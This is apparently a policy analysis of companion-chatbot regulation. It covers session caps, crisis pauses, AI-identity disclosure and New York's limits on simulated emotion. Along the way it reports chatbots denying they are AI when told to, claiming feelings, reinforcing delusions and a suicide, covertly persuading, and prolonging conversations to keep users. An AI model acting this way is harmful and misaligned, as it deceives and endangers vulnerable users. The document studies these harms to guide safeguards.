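Article 18 of China's rules on human-like AI services appears to require reminders about time for all users of the services covered, not only those who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's full translation, one sentence requires the company to remind users who show signs of dependence, prominently, that AI generated the content. The next sentence requires a reminder about time for every two hours of continuous use and doesn't mention dependence. Latham & Watkins instead summarise the two-hour reminder as one of those required when a user shows signs of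 excessive dependence or addiction, a reading that follows the structure of the article less closely.

If the reminder applies to everyone, a widow who talks to a companion character for three hours every evening gets it after two hours. If it applied only to dependent users, the company would first have to decide whether she was dependent, and could avoid reminding her by setting a high threshold for dependence. However, Article 18 doesn't define "continuous", so a company might restart the clock whenever she took a short break.

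The Chinese rules also require a mode for minors that offers time limits and periodic reminders of reality. All users must have an easy way to leave, and the company may not prolong the conversation to hinder them. This rule may matter as much as the reminder, because a user who has already decided to stop needs only to be able to leave.

California began with a weaker reminder in SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots. According to the statutory text reproduced by Sidley, at least every three hours companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and tell them that the chatbot isn't human. By OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, so a reminder at that point would reach very few of them.

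The state has since adopted hard caps on children's chatbot use. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets default limits for users under 18 of one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all the companion chatbots one company controls. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Push notifications, which can prompt children to come back, are also off by default.

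The caps start on 1 July 2027. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's provisions for minors, including the three-hour reminder. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law signed in 2026, then for six months the state will require neither the old reminder nor the new caps.

The caps may also affect adults. A company that doesn't want to determine users' ages can give everyone the protections for children. It may then change the default limits only for users it actually knows to be adults. The widow's conversation would end after an hour unless the company knew she was an adult.

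In late 2025, Character.AI limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day as a step towards ending those chats altogether. The company soon removed the chats for minors, so the change doesn't show whether a two-hour limit works.

### Over-attachment and delusional feedback

A time limit suits emotional over-attachment better than the other harms, because long sessions displace time with other people. If a widow talks to a chatbot from seven to ten every evening, a two-hour limit frees the last hour. She might spend that hour on the phone to her sister, or she might spend it waiting for the next day's session. A company that measured only time on its service would count both outcomes as successes.

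A break reminder can fail if its wording encourages the user to keep talking. China allows companies to deliver the reminder within the dialogue, so a character could tell a widow that two hours have passed and that it hates saying goodbye. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return often. A plain notice outside the conversation would be safer for both children and adults.

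When a conversation reinforces a user's delusion, a session limit might interrupt the repetition that strengthens the belief, and it could also protect sleep. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep and believes he is invincible, and says that ChatGPT should explain the danger and recommend rest. For such a user, a reminder at two in the morning might help more than one triggered by session length.

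Many delusional exchanges continue across sessions. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had about 250 conversations each, averaging 82 messages per conversation. The man who suspects his neighbours could return forty times for twenty minutes each and never reach a session cap. A context cap would remove the suspicious messages that the model builds on, unless the character's memory restored them.

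Adam's Law separately requires memory between conversations to be off by default for children. For those aged 16 or over, the company can provide memory by default only if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening. These controls can stop memory from reinforcing or extending conversations on high-risk topics, or limit conversations with many turns. These provisions address delusional feedback more directly than the one-hour cap, but they don't protect the man, who is an adult.

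Clearing the context may also remove any record that a user has told a character about a suicidal plan. OpenAI was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. When a service clears a conversation, it could keep a short safety note saying that the user may be at risk, but leave out the bleak exchange. The service would have to protect this note carefully because it would be sensitive health information.

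### California's proposal for crisis pauses

AB 1988, a California bill from 2026, would have required a chatbot to stop replying when a user repeatedly expressed an intention or desire to harm themselves or someone else. Its first version required a 20-minute pause. By April, the pause had to last until a person had reviewed the conversation, as GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows.

Under the amended bill, the first such statement would trigger a warning that acknowledges the user's distress, gives contact details for the 988 crisis line and explains that a second statement within 72 hours would start a pause. During the pause, the chatbot would show a similar message and not allow new conversation. A human moderator would then decide what to do under the company's published policy, such as ending the pause, suspending the account or notifying someone. The company couldn't describe the pause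 as a punishment.

The bill's findings state that crisis counselling research supports using a pause to interrupt rumination. Its author, Gail Pellerin, also argued that a break would direct people towards trained professionals, according to *AB 1988* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a counsellor stays with the person during a pause, while a chatbot user may be left alone with a phone number. Nobody in the ResourceBot study reported contacting a crisis service.

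Waiting for a second statement would reduce false alarms. The detector in the earlier example flags 1,350 suicidal users and 9,985 others each week. Suppose half of the first group and a tenth of the second trigger a second flag within 72 hours. The service would then start about 1,674 pauses. Of these, 40% would involve suicidal users, compared with 12% of the first flags. The other 675 suicidal users would get only the warning.

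At five minutes per case, reviewing the pauses would take about 140 hours a week. One reviewer on duty at all times could just keep up if cases arrived evenly, but they wouldn't. If reviewers worked only office hours, a user whose pause began at 11 p.m. might wait until 9 a.m. The amended bill set no maximum wait, so the original 20 minutes was safer for the user in this respect.

The industry association CCIA (2026) opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that a prescribed response would raise privacy concerns and could stop companies from adapting to new guidance. CCIA's members have an interest in lighter rules, but the argument about adapting is reasonable because nobody has established how long a pause should last. The privacy concern also has some force because a stranger at the company would read an intimate conversation. However, this human review is also the bill's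 main protection against an automated mistake.

The Assembly passed AB 1988, but three Senate committee hearings in June 2026 were cancelled at Pellerin's request. The bill appears to have lapsed, since the 2025–2026 session has ended and CalMatters (2026) is moving its bill tracker to the next one. Under Adam's Law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must notify a parent through a linked account, where this is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The law doesn't require a crisis pause.

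### Cutting off a suicidal user

Session length is a poor guide to suicide risk, because one reply in the first five minutes can do harm. The limit may also end a session during a crisis. Suppose the depressed sixteen-year-old has been talking to a companion character for 58 minutes when she says that she is a burden to her family. If the service ends the session two minutes later, she could easily take this as confirmation that she is a burden. The provision in Adam's Law that sets the one-hour limit contains no exception for a user in crisis.

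Morrin and colleagues compare abruptly ending a conversation to a psychotherapist walking out of the room. They cite research in which imposed or early endings to therapy were associated with worse outcomes, and evidence that people often improve during a supported call to a crisis line, an improvement that disconnection can interrupt. As with the research on hours of chatbot use, the cause in the therapy research may run the other way, since people who are doing badly may be more likely to leave. Morrin and colleagues accept that this evidence doesn't prove that a particular chatbot rule is harmful, and recommend supervised experiments that compare ways of ending a conversation.

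But letting a conversation continue can be worse. The Assembly committee's analysis includes a lawsuit's account of a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. A two-hour cap would have ended that session halfway through, though nobody can know whether he would have survived.

Whether to cut off suicidal users in general depends on how often the chatbot replies badly. Suppose 1,000 of them reach the cap in a year. If the conversations continued, 5% would receive a bad reply that raised their chance of injury by five percentage points, causing 2.5 extra injuries. Cutting everyone off prevents those injuries, but also disconnects the 950 who would have received acceptable replies. If this raised their chance of injury by more than about 0.26 percentage points, the cap would do more harm than good:

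2.5 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.26%

Nobody has measured either effect, so the company can't show that a cap is safe by pointing to the bad replies it prevents. If a model replied badly to half of these users, the balance could easily change.

When the sixteen-year-old reaches the limit, the company could also end the role-play and switch her to a plain crisis assistant. The assistant would receive a note of what she had said instead of the full conversation. It would ask whether she was safe and offer to connect her to 988 or help her write to her mother. The time limit would apply again once the immediate danger had passed. The switch would remove the character and the long context, which are the likely sources of bad replies, without leaving her alone. Clinicians would still have to test this approach, including on users who have learned that mentioning suicide gets them more time.

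## Telling users they are talking to an AI

Identity disclosure is one of the cheapest mitigations a chatbot company can adopt, and one of the first that lawmakers required. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, write that regulators until recently treated companion chatbots as a low-risk use of AI, subject only to basic transparency duties under the EU's AI Act. Four different measures go by the name of disclosure:

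| Measure | What the company does | Belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | States at the start that the user is talking to an AI | "A person is writing to me" |
| Repeated notice | States it again at intervals, or displays a permanent label | The same belief, if it returns during long use |
| Ban on claiming to be human | Prevents the chatbot from describing itself as a person | The same belief, if the chatbot's replies encourage it |
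| Ban on claiming feelings or consciousness | Prevents replies such as "I missed you" | "It feels something for me" |

A company can display notices as fixed text outside the conversation. The bans are harder to implement because they apply to whatever the model generates, so the company has to train, test and monitor the model. Without a ban, a character could describe its childhood while a notice on the screen identifies it as an AI.

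### Whether users are mistaken

The safety argument for disclosure depends on three claims: some users don't realise they are talking to software, this mistake leads them to trust the chatbot too much or become attached to it, and a notice reduces the harm by correcting the mistake.

In some settings, people are unsure whether they are talking to a human or an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed 503 British adults and found that 63% had experienced this uncertainty. It combined their accounts with others from Reddit. Of the 356 reports, 277 concerned customer service and only seven concerned AI companions or therapy. These counts don't measure how common confusion is, because the researchers chose the Reddit threads to find rarer cases. Still, someone who picks a companion character from a menu has little reason to think a person is typing, although the paper suggests that users may become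 less aware of this over time.

The widow already knows that her companion character is software and is attached to it anyway, so an opening notice would tell her nothing new. Her case seems typical. According to Scientific American, the users who grieved when the companion service Soulmate closed knew that their companions weren't real people. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion* traces this tendency to 1966, when researchers first observed that people attribute empathy to a program they know is a machine. Such users' attachment doesn't come from mistaking software for a person, so telling them they are talking to an AI can't remove it.

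A notice fails for a different reason with the user who wrote a ghost story with an AI character and came to believe that the character remembered her from another life. She already accepts that she is talking to an AI but is mistaken about what the AI is, so the notice doesn't contradict anything she believes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this animism, the attribution of sentience or an inner life to a non-living system, and notes that people can do it without seeing the system as human. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people, all of whom misjudged the chatbot's sentience. In 18 of those cases, the chatbot had claimed feelings or implied that it was sentient.

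A better notice for her would be "This character's statements about its feelings are generated text and are not evidence that it has any." The company could defend that sentence without settling whether software could ever be conscious. But she might decide that the company was hiding the truth, especially if the character told her so in its next message.

### What labels change in experiments

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI affects how close they feel to it, at least when they would otherwise believe it is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students at German universities spent about 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal answers with a partner. The partner's answers came either from real students or from a Google language model playing invented students.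 The researchers told each participant, truthfully or not, that the partner was a human or an AI.

Among the 334 participants in this comparison, those who believed their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17 on average, compared with 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI. The latter group also wrote about 8% less. But closeness rose by about 1.0 points during the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.2 under the human label. Much of the gap therefore seems to have existed before the conversation began, and the AI label did little to stop closeness from growing.

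This probably overstates the effect a notice would have on companion users, most of whom already know they are talking to an AI. The study compared people who believed their partner was human with people who didn't. Its participants were also healthy students who had just met their partner, while the widow has known her character for months.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults, most of whom didn't need it. In July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect on 2 August, the participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and conceal that goal.

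| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion or to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People did notice it, since 97.8% of the group that saw only the label remembered it. It probably made no difference because 98–99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions did give people new information, and they halved the effect.

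The man who suspects his neighbours knows that the character is an AI, so a label is unlikely to make its agreement less convincing. A notice that the character tends to agree with users and has no information about his neighbours might work better. But this result may not apply to him, because he wants the character to be right and the participants had no such stake in the chatbot's argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices and respond less over time.

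Research on empathy supports the same conclusion as the study of students. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply, and people rated the ones labelled "human" as more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another in which people felt equally heard by accurately labelled AI and human responders. Labelling a comforting reply as AI-written makes it somewhat less comforting, but people still take comfort from it.

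How a company presents its chatbot can also weaken a notice that it is an AI. People disclosed slightly more personal information to chatbots introduced as human, even when they knew the chatbots weren't, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found evidence that describing language models as companions leads people to credit them with emotional and cognitive abilities. A one-line notice is unlikely to counteract the effect of giving a chatbot a name, personality and memory.

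Most of these experiments involved brief encounters, so they are weak evidence about attachment over months. They also don't show whether disclosure makes anyone more or less lonely.

### Whether reminders can hurt

Repeated reminders might harm some users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens their attachment to the chatbot, so a reminder could strengthen the bond that lawmakers want it to weaken.

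They also expect reminders to cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, and an isolated person may feel lonelier each time the service reminds them. In the most extreme case, they fear that a reminder could encourage a user to think of death as a way to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed that wish.

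The distress is plausible, but the evidence is limited. One message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. The experiments also give little support to the argument about confiding. Kleinert and colleagues found no significant difference in how much students disclosed under the two labels, and a study reported by PsyPost found slightly more disclosure to chatbots introduced as human. Isolated users may behave differently from students, since they could have more reason to fear other people's judgement.

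Defenders of reminders could reply that awareness fades during long role-play, or that young children may not have understood the opening notice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. They want research on when to give reminders and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how to word them and how they affect emotional dependence. None of the experiments above tested repeated reminders on people who were already attached to an AI companion.

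Suppose over-attachment injures 50 of the invented service's users a year, and 2% of those injured believed a person was writing to them. A notice that corrected every such mistake could prevent at most one injury a year. If repeated reminders caused more than one injury a year among users who already knew they were talking to an AI, they would do more harm than good. An opening notice would probably achieve most of the benefit without that risk.

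### Whether a chatbot admits to being an AI

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers train models to identify themselves as AI whenever someone asks directly, so that a user who becomes unsure can find out. A company that builds on another firm's model can leave out a label, but it would find trained behaviour harder to remove. Users who enjoy role-play would also avoid constant reminders that they are talking to an AI.

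One proposal separates identity from role. It would require an AI playing a character to answer "Are you human?" truthfully, because that question is about identity. The character could still say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is about its role, without denying that it is an AI.

Current models don't reliably tell users they are AI. *RealityTest* asked 17 text models in realistic roles direct questions about their identity, and the rate at which they clearly identified themselves as AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. When *RealityTest* told some of the best models never to say they were AI, the rate fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% with no role or instructions to below 5%.

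A professional role can also make a model less likely to reveal that it is AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models revealed this in over 99% of replies without a role, but much less often with one. The same model could disclose far more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. A company therefore has to test each role, because a good result in general chat doesn't show that the model will disclose in a role.

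Disclosure on request also misses people who never ask. When *RealityTest* gave people ambiguous scenarios and asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of the answers were direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" Others were questions about the speaker's life or tasks for the speaker to do, and 37% included no explicit attempt to find out.

### Disclosure duties in state law

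All twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require companies to tell users clearly and conspicuously that they are communicating with an AI. Some require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices during long conversations. Several have stricter rules for minors, such as California's three-hour reminder.

Washington has the broadest rule against chatbots claiming to be human. From 2027, companies there must prevent chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user, whereas several other states prohibit this only with minors. The word "expressly" may still allow evasive answers, such as replying "I'm whoever you need me to be" when a user asks whether the character is real. *RealityTest* would count that reply as a failure to disclose.

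Several of the laws also prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other licensed occupations, such as dietitians and lawyers. These rules may prevent more harm than a general notice. A depressed user who knows that a character is an AI might still believe that it provides professional care and put off seeing a doctor.

Like a session limit, a timed notice can arrive in the middle of a crisis. Being told that no human is listening could make the sixteen-year-old feel more alone. Where the law allows, the company should delay the notice until the crisis has passed, or combine it with an offer to connect her to a person.

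### New York's limits on simulated emotion

New York has gone beyond disclosure by restricting how a chatbot may behave with children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. They include the promotion of self-harm and sexually explicit material, but most concern the relationship between the child and the chatbot:

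| Restricted feature | What a character could no longer do with the sixteen-year-old |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Tell her "I missed you" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Call itself her best friend |
| Expressing personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Ask her to stay because it would be lonely |
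| Flattery or sycophancy | Praise an unfounded theory |
| Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions | Ask how she feels after she has changed the subject |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Bring up what she said about her mother yesterday |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Tell her not to confide in her mother |

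The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including both the companion characters and the general chat. Narrow tools, such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else, are exempt. A company may offer the restricted features only if it has checked the user's age with an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. An adult's own statement of age isn't enough, so the widow too would lose "I missed you" unless she proved her age. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

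Restricting these behaviours has better experimental support than displaying a notice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of a model raised every measure of attachment, including reliance and willingness to share personal information. But attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions and was lower with the strongest. A company that only toned down a very affectionate character might therefore leave users just as attached, or more so. The participants were also adults, so the results may not apply to the children New York's restrictions protect.

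Some of the restrictions could make a child less safe. If the sixteen-year-old mentioned suicide on Monday, the rule on personal information might stop the service from using that fact on Tuesday, even to respond more carefully. The rule on unprompted emotional questions might stop a character from checking on her after she changed the subject. New York's existing companion law still requires companies to respond to signs of suicide risk, but the new text doesn't specify how its restrictions apply alongside that requirement.

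*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats a simpler example from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child mentions a peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, and the law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn her. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could also force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The group has an obvious stake in the law, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. The attorney general can issue regulations, and one that explicitly exempts safety information would remove the most dangerous ambiguity.

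### What disclosure can do for each harm

**Reinforcement of suicidal ideation.** Telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't change a reply that encourages suicide, and a user in despair may believe the reply even knowing an AI wrote it. Disclosure helps mainly when a user thinks a human counsellor is already looking after them. In that case, banning the system from posing as a person or a therapist could lead the user to seek real help. A badly timed reminder that the system is an AI could also do harm.

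**Emotional over-attachment.** An opening notice might slightly slow attachment in a new user who would otherwise think the character was human. It should do little for the widow. Banning the character from claiming to have feelings is more promising, because it removes replies that could make her feel guilty about leaving. She could still become attached to a character that never claimed to love her, because it was always available.

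**Delusional feedback.** Notices could help most with mistaken beliefs about the chatbot, provided they address what the user believes. For example, a user who thinks a character remembers her from another life needs to know how the service stores and generates its "memories". Banning the character from claiming to be conscious would also stop it from confirming her belief. For a man who suspects his neighbours, a notice would help less than training the character not to endorse suspicions it has no grounds for.

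### The right to know

Disclosure can be justified even if it prevents no injuries. A widow who talks to an AI character decides what to tell it, how much of her evening to give it, and whether to think of it as a friend. She can't make those decisions properly if she thinks it is a person. A company that misleads her about this has wronged her, even if she never finds out and feels better for it.

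Users' right to know that they are talking to an AI matters because deception can be pleasant. When Kleinert and colleagues told students that all their partners were human, those who had personal conversations with the AI felt closer to it than others did to real people (4.48 compared with 3.85). False beliefs about chatbots' consciousness may have benefits too. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites research in which people who saw chatbots as more conscious and humanlike viewed them more positively, and these positive views were associated with better moods and relationships. If only injuries counted, a company could defend a comforting lie by showing that its users were happier, but a right to know rules out that defence.

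Disclosure also matters to people other than the user. Gausen and colleagues argue that if chatbots can pass as human, people will have to treat every message and phone call with suspicion, including those from real people. Assessors would miss this loss if they looked only at injuries to individual users.

A name and a warm manner don't deceive a user who chose them knowing that the character was software, although Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) treats humanlike design itself as a form of deception. Users who already know they are talking to an AI don't have a right to a reminder every hour. They should still get a truthful answer whenever they sincerely ask, even in the middle of a story. If it's unclear whether the question is part of the story, the chatbot can briefly answer out of character with little disruption.

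Users' right to know may also extend to the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden. If the invented service trained its characters to prolong conversations, the widow might well want to know, so the company should tell her this in addition to labeling the characters as AI. In its risk register, the company should list the opening notice and truthful answers as duties to users, and should not count them as reducing harm unless a trial among its own users finds that they do.
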